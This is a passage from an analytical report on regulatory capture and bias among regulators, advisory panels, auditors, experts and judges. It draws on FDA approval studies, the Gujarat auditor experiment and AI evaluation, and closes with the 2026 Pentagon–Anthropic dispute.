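A government could refuse to hire people from AI companies or stop its own staff from joining them. The usual objection is that it would then struggle to find anyone who could judge a model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, resources are concentrated and companies know more than their regulators. A regulator without technical staff would know even less. Marsh would have to take the developer's word for what Kestrel's test results meant, so the developer could influence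 her without offering her anything.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw this as a problem. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts have ties to industry or would look for a job there after leaving government. Experts in nine interviews said companies use their information advantage to influence policy, for instance by withholding details about their systems. Expertise can also change what officials want. A former congressional staffer said technical staff sometimes make lawmakers less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could reflect industry influence, or the staff may recognise rules that wouldn't work.

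Studies from other fields support part of the reply. Tabakovic and Wollmann found clear favouritism, but they also warn that restrictions on later jobs could discourage talented people from becoming examiners. deHaan and colleagues expect that closing the revolving door would force the SEC to pay more or accept weaker lawyers. Matching AI companies' pay would be much harder. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with non-industry funding, but this would take time. An agency that recruits an expert from industry may also fail to keep them, as happened when Collin Burns was removed as CAISI's director within days.

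Kempf favours a narrower restriction that would stop analysts only from joining firms they had recently rated. At Moody's, this would have left most of the incentive to do good work in place, because 27 percent of analysts joined a major bank but only 13 percent joined one whose deals they had rated. In AI, the same rule might work almost like a complete ban, because an official who had ruled on models from every leading developer could not join any of them until the cooling-off period ended.

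## Decision records of agencies and expert panels

Employment records can show favours to a particular firm, but they reveal little about whether an agency as a whole approves too much or too little. The best evidence on that question comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. It can approve a harmful drug (a false approval) or refuse a good one (a false refusal). Researchers can see when it approved each drug, what happened to the drug afterwards, and how the agency's outside advisers voted.

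### Blame for approvals and refusals

Critics have long argued that FDA staff take the blame for false approvals but hardly ever for false refusals. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* repeats a story from Henry Miller, a former FDA official, whose supervisor agreed that the data on a new drug were compelling but wouldn't sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Miller's example of a visible mistake is the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which temporarily paralysed a small number of people. The victims of delay are harder to see. *Deadly Overcaution*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, asks how many patients died waiting for each drug that the FDA proudly announces.

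In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson applies this argument to technology regulators in general, as part of a case against special laws for AI. He argues that staff who fear bad headlines will demand more than the law requires, much as a company's compliance officers do, and the FDA is his most vivid example. But he also thinks that ambitious officials may chase popular targets for publicity, and that officials who want a job in industry may go easy on companies, so his theory allows for regulators being either too strict or too lenient. His account of the FDA relies mainly on commentary, including an article that Miller co-wrote, so it is not independent of Miller's.

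Some numbers fit the theory. An "approvable letter" told a company that the FDA would approve its drug if the company met certain conditions, such as supplying more data. A researcher at Tufts University counted 35 of these letters from 2001 to 2004, with an average delay of 20 months before approval. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive later counted 36 since January 2006 alone. In between, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and the FDA faced heavy criticism. Staff may have become more afraid of blame, or they may have learned from Vioxx and raised their standards for good reason.

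*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) found that the conventional standard for drug approval is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. If fear of blame were the main influence, the standard should be too strict for every kind of drug. The researchers estimated the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one, then calculated how much risk of a false approval the FDA should accept for each disease. The conventional standard accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug passes its trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best figure was about 24 to 28 percent, so the standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the standard was too lenient. These results depend on how the researchers valued the harms, and they describe a convention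 rather than the FDA's actual decisions, which can be more flexible.

Sometimes that flexibility favours approval. Ramachandran (2022) told a congressional committee that the FDA had approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab using an unvalidated, indirect measure of benefit. Several experts, including some on the agency's own advisory committee, had raised concerns about serious safety risks. If the FDA had cared only about avoiding blame for a harmful drug, it could easily have justified refusing approval.

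### Reputation, patients and the press

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's strict and lenient decisions both protect its reputation for reliable judgement, on which its power depends. Withdrawing an approval means admitting a mistake, while waiting gives the agency time to learn more about a drug. But waiting can also hurt its reputation, and how much depends on who complains. If Carpenter is right, the FDA will approve a drug once further delay would hurt its reputation more than further study would protect it.

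Carpenter's *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) analyzed review times for hundreds of drugs. The FDA approved drugs faster when the press paid more attention to the disease they treated and when the richest organization representing its patients had more money. Fear of approving a harmful drug wouldn't by itself predict this, since such a drug would embarrass the agency whichever disease it treated. However, the press may also write more about diseases that badly need a treatment, and statistical adjustments can only partly account for that.

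People with AIDS did the most to draw attention to delays in drug approval. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes someone who recalls that the FDA had been so focused on its protective role that it was "protecting people to death" without realizing it. *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (Olson 2002) reports that from 1980 to 1992 the agency took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a drug. Complaints from AIDS activists, other patients and drug companies led Congress to pass the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency promised faster decisions in return.

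Philipson, Sun and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the benefits of this speed far outweighed any loss of safety. If that is right, the FDA had been too slow, and outside pressure improved its decisions on balance.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The 1992 law also gave researchers a way to study time pressure. It set review deadlines of six months for "priority" drugs and 12 months for others. Congress cut the longer deadline to 10 months in 1997, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

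In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14 percent of drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

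Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports them as 15 percent of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. He admitted to missing four or five black box warnings but accused the FDA of missing many too. The percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result. The two sides also seem to have counted differently, because fewer than a third of the drugs in Carpenter's data fell just before a deadline.

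A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), used data on 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008 to test whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the monthly rate of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, the rate had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. The study also examined the later safety record of 337 drugs. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new black box warning and about seven times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

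Carpenter and colleagues explain this by what outsiders can see. A missed deadline is immediately visible, and Congress can respond by cutting the agency's funds. The damage from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Near a deadline, the agency could therefore face more blame for delay than for a bad approval, the reverse of the usual pattern, which would make approval the safer choice. But the FDA could also meet the deadline by sending an application back to the company, which Carpenter and colleagues consider much less risky for the agency's reputation. Their data include only drugs that the agency eventually approved, so they can't show how often it sent applications back.

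Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs may both take longer to review and turn out to be less safe. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 study left out obvious factors like this and contained clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding controls, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also criticized the 2008 study. He had better access to the agency's records than outsiders did, but he also had a reason to defend the agency.

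Unwritten deadlines provide better evidence that haste matters. Cohen, Gurun and Li, in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals in many countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. According to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), about 20 percent come in December, whereas an even spread would put about 8 percent there. Patients taking drugs approved in these surges later suffered more hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The difficulty of reviewing these drugs is not an obvious explanation, since there is no clear reason why reviews of difficult drugs would tend to finish at these times.

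According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the FDA replied that before the 1992 law, almost 40 percent of its approvals came in December, and that it has spread them more evenly since. Cohen and colleagues think regulators are clearing pending applications to meet targets they set themselves. This explanation doesn't require fear of blame or hope of a better job, and it is closer to the leisure motive in the research on judges.

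### Votes by experts with industry ties

Before deciding on a drug, the FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on questions about it. The agency usually takes the vote seriously but doesn't have to follow it. Many of the experts have worked for drug companies, including the one seeking approval.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared 15,739 votes from 1997 to 2011 with the financial interests that 1,379 committee members had reported. It found a significant link between votes and financial ties only for members whose ties were to the sponsor alone. Two earlier studies with less data had found no significant link, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). The last column of the table illustrates the odds using a hypothetical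 member with no ties who votes for the sponsor 60 percent of the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor in this example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 63% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

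The effect of a tie to the sponsor in this example is close to the 10 percentage points Pham-Kanter later gave in a talk, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

Ties to several companies may be less of a problem because an expert with five clients has less to lose by annoying one of them than an expert with only one client, and a vote that pleases the sponsor may displease its rivals. But companies may also pick advisers who already believe in their drugs, much as they may hire stock analysts who already like them, and Pham-Kanter's data can't rule this out. The data also showed no detectable bias among members whose ties were only to competitors, although financial interest alone should have turned those members against the sponsor.

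Other researchers have found less. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reports a consistent but weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, it found that members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. It also found that after Congress effectively excluded experts with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and they voted for approval more often. This is broadly consistent with Leaver's model of complaints, in which less able deciders are more lenient, but no one has tested whether the drop in expertise caused the increase in approval votes.

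In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand review 18 studies and find mixed evidence on whether financial ties are associated with how committee members vote. The evidence is much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. This may partly reflect who attends, since speakers volunteer and companies have an incentive to help their supporters take part.

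Committees also include patient and consumer representatives, whose ties are usually indirect. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked at 234 meetings with votes from 2013 to 2022. (Kanter is listed as Pham-Kanter on the 2014 study.) At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 percent the group took money from the sponsor itself. Representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes. The ties still complicate Carpenter's account, because some of the patient groups that complain about delay may depend on funding from companies that profit from faster decisions.

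### Payments after the vote, and ethics boards

Disclosure rules mostly cover an expert's current interests. *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Hayes and Prasad) cites an analysis of 385 meetings, 27 percent of which had at least one voting member with a past financial tie. Future payments are even harder to regulate, because they haven't been made when the expert votes.

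In 2018, the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 107 doctors who had voted on drugs that the FDA then approved. Over about four years, 40 of them each received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competing companies, and 26 of the 40 received more than $100,000. The prospect of such payments could influence votes, much as the prospect of an industry job could influence a regulator in the revolving door. But companies may simply hire the leading experts in a field, whom the FDA also invites onto its committees. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare later payments to experts who voted for a drug with payments to equally prominent colleagues who voted against it.

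Similar concerns apply to the ethics boards at universities and hospitals that decide whether a study may recruit human subjects. Eric Campbell and colleagues (2006) surveyed board members at 100 academic institutions for *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry*. More than a third had a financial relationship with industry in the previous year. About 15 percent said their board had considered at least one study from a company they had ties to or from one of its competitors. Of those members, almost a quarter never disclosed the tie to the board, and about a fifth always voted on such studies.

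About 86 percent of respondents had never thought that another member's ties improperly affected a decision. But they might not have noticed, and members who did let a tie influence them had little reason to say so. The survey measured how common conflicts were and how members handled them, but it had no voting records to compare with the answers.

### Voting in turn or all at once

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees usually voted aloud, one after another. That year the agency announced that they would vote simultaneously, because it was concerned that early votes could influence later ones (FDA Law Blog, *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process*, 2007). The share of questions with a unanimous vote fell from about 45 percent under the old method to 26 percent under the new one.

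Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how much members had been copying each other. When everyone votes at once, agreement can come only from the evidence and the discussion, so extra agreement when members vote in turn suggests herding. They estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They also estimate that an average of 9 percent of sequential votes, or about one vote on a 12-person committee, were the result of herding. The second figure is much lower because a willingness to herd changes an expert's vote only when she disagrees with the earlier votes.

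The 2007 change stopped experts from seeing how others had voted before they cast their own votes, but it did not remove the motive to please drug companies. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know each expert's opinion, and its guidance explains that each vote should be identified with the person who cast it. An expert who worried about her standing with drug companies therefore had the same worry under both methods. She could no longer use others' votes as information or as cover. A rheumatologist who follows a cardiologist's vote on a heart risk is herding, but she may also be improving the committee's advice.

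Congress tightened the rules on conflicts of interest in 2007, which weakens the comparison of votes before and after that year. Some of the fall in unanimity could come from new members rather than the new method. The same problem affects the finding that committees without conflicted experts approved more.

Simultaneous voting did not remove every effect of speaking order either. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of a panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 at which at least one member dissented. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. Simple herding would predict the opposite, since late speakers have heard the most opinions they could copy. Perhaps the first speakers shape the majority's view, and a member who disagrees speaks too late to change it.

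### How far the comparison with AI goes

Dickinson's prediction of excessive caution is plausible for AI too, because a false approval would be as visible there as in medicine. But the FDA's record suggests that an agency's caution depends on how loudly people complain about delay.

AI developers complain loudly about delay. AIDS patients had to organize before the FDA came under pressure to approve drugs faster, whereas the leading AI developers are already large companies with access to senior politicians. They can also argue that delay helps foreign rivals, which a drug company seldom can. The people who would suffer from a rare AI disaster don't know in advance that they would be its victims, and they have no equivalent of a patient group. By Carpenter's reasoning, an AI regulator with no strong safety constituency would tend to approve too early. This matches the case in the threshold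 example where pressure from the firm makes Marsh too lenient.

The legal default also matters, because fear of blame leads to excessive caution only where someone has the power to refuse. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so an official who does nothing keeps the drug off the market. Under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, a developer can go ahead if officials do nothing during their period of early access. A short testing period could also encourage the rushed work that Carpenter and colleagues describe. However, their evidence is disputed, and testers who run out of time can at least report that they did.

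AI regulators also have weaker evidence than drug regulators. Drug companies usually have to run controlled trials on patients, which measure a drug's benefits and side effects. Most tests of AI models measure what a model can do under artificial conditions, and they can't reliably predict how millions of users will behave. Weaker evidence leaves more room for an official's own incentives to affect the decision, and it makes mistakes harder to find afterwards. The studies of FDA deadlines relied on withdrawals, warnings and reports of side effects. Researchers couldn't repeat those studies for AI models because no comparable record exists.

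The evidence on panels is easier to apply. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that an expert who advises only the developer under review is a bigger concern than one who advises several, and banning all industry ties could deprive a panel of much of its expertise. Herding is simpler to reduce. A panel could have its members write down their views on a model before anyone speaks, then publish each member's first view alongside the final vote.

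## Experiments with judges, auditors and experts

Experiments can remove much of the doubt about motives that court and agency records leave, because the researcher randomly assigns who pays each participant or which side the participant works for.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative experiment of this kind used real audit reports and real money. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

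The existing system had rules against cheating. Auditors could lose their certificates for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying 24,000 on average, which suggests many auditors skipped some of the measurements. To check, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places. For particulates from boilers, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent over it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the engineers' readings.

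At about half of the plants, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditor and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. The engineers also re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a pollutant was within the limit in 29 percent of readings. The new system cut this by about 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most harshly. The pollution result is less secure because it depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard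 deviations.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and the new system at the same time. The same firm reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the new system. These firms could evidently report honestly, and they did so more often when it was in their interest.

Because the experiment tested the four changes as a package, much less is known about each one.

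| Change | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None |
| Flat fee from a common fund | None on the fund itself. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, because firms that received it still reported less honestly at their other plants |
| Re-measurement by engineers | Tentative. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after engineers had recently re-measured one of their plants |
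| Bonus for accuracy | Suggestive. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system |

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others to work. If plants could pick their own auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with engineers checking the readings.

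Checking worked in Gujarat because a second team could go back to the same chimney, typically within a couple of weeks, and measure its pollution again. A second team could also rerun a test of an AI model's abilities. But no instrument measures whether a model is safe enough to release, so an AI auditor's overall judgement would be harder to check than her test results.

### Bias that people don't notice

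Financial auditors often have to make judgements that nobody can check so directly. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential investor in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

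That is a modest gap, but the auditors had nothing to gain from it and knew they wouldn't have to defend their answers to a client. They also had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

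The researchers tested whether people believe their own biased judgements, using 112 paid volunteers who were not auditors. In groups of four, the volunteers played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients, then privately estimated the company's value in a report that only the experimenter would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

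The agents knew that their roles had affected their estimates, but they underestimated the effect. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimate by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million. These effects add up to only about $1 million, while the gap between the two groups' estimates was nearly $8 million.

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the figure the client had already given, so agents sticking close to that figure does not fully explain it. A $3 bonus is a weak reason to try hard, so the agents may have been careless as well as biased.

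Pay affected what agents told their clients more than what they privately believed. Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if the price suited their client, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. Those hoping for future business accepted their client's valuation unchanged only 17 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for the other agents. The changes they suggested usually made the valuation even more favourable to the client. The three groups did not differ significantly in how biased their private beliefs were. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay on those beliefs because each pay scheme had fewer than 20 agents, but agents on a flat fee were clearly biased too.

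Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction". They argue that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, heavier penalties for corruption will do little, because people who think they are being honest see no reason to change. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this theory has limits, since the same firms became much more honest once their incentives changed. The type of task may explain the difference, because it is probably harder to deceive oneself about a pollution reading than about an accounting problem with no clear answer. Marsh faces both kinds of task when she decides whether to release Kestrel. She can look up how many dangerous questions the model answered, but she has to judge whether that makes it too dangerous to release.

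### Experts who work for one side

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues found a similar bias among forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in a 2013 experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 experts to assess how dangerous a group of sex offenders was, in what the experts thought was a real legal case. All the experts read the same files, but the researchers randomly assigned each one to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence.

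According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts were treated the same except for a talk of about 15 minutes from a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. On a common psychopathy checklist, prosecution experts scored the offenders in the three main files about three points higher on average than defence experts did. If one expert from each side had assessed the same offender, as often happens in court, the prosecution expert's score would have been more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairings. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3 percent of the time.

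The bias was smaller on a second, more standardized test, which fits the idea that discretion makes bias easier. Experience made no difference. The experts accepted that such bias existed but generally attributed it to people unlike themselves. For instance, public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Court records had already shown that experts tend to favour the side that hires them. In *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) explain that these records could not show why, because lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them. Random assignment rules out such selection in the experiment, but it probably happens in real cases. For *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents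 of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. An AI developer that picks its own evaluator could benefit by choosing someone sympathetic who becomes more so once hired.

Later experiments have been less consistent. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Participants gave similar credibility ratings whether they were told they worked for the defence, for lawyers on the prosecution side or for the court, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence that undermined the allegation. A structured method for comparing rival explanations reduced neither kind of bias. The paper also describes two earlier sets of experiments on credibility, only one of which created a bias by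 giving participants a letter from one side.

Lower stakes may partly explain Otzipka and Volbert's weaker results. Their participants knew they were in an online study and received course credit or a voucher for five or seven euros. Murrie's participants earned $100 per file and thought their scores would affect whether real people were locked up.

### Known and unknown audiences

Moore and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that when people must justify their judgements to someone whose preferences they know, they tend to shift their judgements towards those preferences. They also cite a study in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than auditors who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

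In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people consider the evidence more carefully when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. But people have to know about the audience before they make up their minds. If they find out afterwards, they mostly look for ways to defend their decision.

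If Marsh answers only to the minister who has promised to be tough on AI, she knows which decision will please him. But her safest course is to read both laboratory trials closely if she also expects to explain her reading of them to scientists she has never met. Making a decision public isn't enough to have this effect, because the decision-maker may still know what the audience wants. Members of the FDA's advisory committees vote in public, but they know what the company seeking approval wants.

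### What moves judges in the laboratory

Experiments with judges have mostly varied the case rather than the judge's career prospects. They are still relevant because ambition can influence a ruling more when the law constrains that ruling less.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. They randomly varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and what a weak precedent held. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. A judge's written opinion in an AI case may be an equally poor guide to what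 influenced her.

The sample was so small that a gap of 45 points amounts to only about seven judges, and a later experiment did not find the same effect. In a preregistered study, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered and at best weak evidence that the law did.

The weak effect of legal rules has held up better than the effect of sympathy. In *Judges in the Lab*, 299 judges from seven countries decided a criminal appeal, and precedent had a barely detectable effect. But the precedents were horizontal, meaning they came from a court at the same level, and the case was an international one that few of the judges would normally hear. A federal trial judge is likely to pay much closer attention to a recent Supreme Court decision on the same point.

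The main evidence that legal training protects judges from bias comes from an experiment that Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2016. They asked 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public to interpret statutes. Cultural and political values predicted the public's answers but not the judges'. Yet the same values divided the judges, much as they did the public, on issues such as climate change and marijuana legalization. Legal training seems to protect legal reasoning without making judges less partisan in general.

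If that applies to AI, judges' politics should influence them less on some status questions than on risk questions. Deciding whether "author" in a copyright statute can include a machine is a problem of interpretation like those in the experiment. Estimating how dangerous a model is is more like assessing climate change. However, Kahan and colleagues studied political values, and a judge who can ignore her politics may still be influenced by the prospect of promotion.

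### A simulated market for AI evaluation

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) varied an AI evaluator's incentives in a computer simulation. They modelled six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The developers, funders and regulator made their strategic choices using language models in some runs and fixed rules in others.

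Dave and colleagues mainly study whether evaluators should keep their tests secret, but they include a small comparison on "evaluator capture", in which the evaluator depends on money from the developers it tests. In this version, developers that pay can submit a model many times per round, keep the best score, and get early information about what will score well on new tests. The researchers based this partly on real events, including Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on the ranking site Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

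The rule of keeping the best score makes some inflation almost inevitable. If a model's measured score varies randomly around its true level, the best of ten attempts will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

The researchers compared two pairs of language-model runs, each with one run with capture and one without. In both pairs, capture slightly widened the gap between published scores and how well the models served customers. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average while devoting less of its budget to safety. The market was less concentrated with capture in these runs but more concentrated with capture in a set of 30 rule-based runs, and neither difference in concentration was statistically established.

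These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not observations of a real market. Dave and colleagues made the advantage of early information large enough to stand out from random variation, and removed the usual delay in reporting scores to maximize the effect. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and say it can't predict the size of any real effect. The language models playing companies may also just reproduce descriptions of company behavior from their training data.

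The simulation also leaves out the kind of bias that Moore and Murrie studied. Its evaluator sells extra attempts and early information but never has to decide whether to be lenient towards a client. The simulation therefore can't show whether an evaluator who depends on a developer's fees would interpret an ambiguous result in the developer's favour.

### Invented cases and small stakes

None of these experiments asked judges, auditors or experts to rule on AI, and most offered participants little or nothing for favouring one side. Real career incentives are much larger, so the laboratory results may understate the effect of such incentives. But real judges and officials usually have more than an hour to decide, and they may have to persuade colleagues, answer opposing lawyers or face an appeal. These conditions could reduce a bias that appears when someone decides alone.

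Researchers can't easily make up for the shortage of real decision-makers by recruiting students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) ran the same experiment with 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges and the law didn't, while the reverse was true of the students. This difference is also a reason for caution about the private estimates in Moore and colleagues' study, which came from volunteers, not auditors.

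AI evaluators might be easier to study than judges because much of their work is interpreting written test results. An experimenter could give practising evaluators identical results for a model like Kestrel and vary only whether the developer, a rival or a government commissioned the report.

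## Government and court decisions on AI danger, 2025 and 2026

Incentives were not randomly assigned to the judges and officials who ruled on AI danger in 2025 and 2026. A report of a single case can show that a judge or official could have gained from a ruling, that other people were pressing for it, and when it came, but not why the judge or official made it. Readers can still compare the personal gain a critic might allege with the legal or policy reasons that would explain the ruling without it.

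### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The biggest case began as a contract negotiation. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, it asked the company to drop its limits on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, because it believed Claude couldn't yet do either safely. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these largely undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

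Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company three days to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

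Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Pentagon to make the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on March 3.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Challenges to actions under the newer statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin heard the challenges to the designation under the older statute and to the two announcements.

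Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while a lawsuit continues, on March 26. To get it, Anthropic had to show only that it would probably win the case and would suffer lasting harm in the meantime. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin noted that the government had never before put this label on an American company. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) still let the Pentagon stop using Claude and switch to another supplier.

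On April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation. According to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026), they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) contrasted this loss with the victory in California, but the panel had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful.

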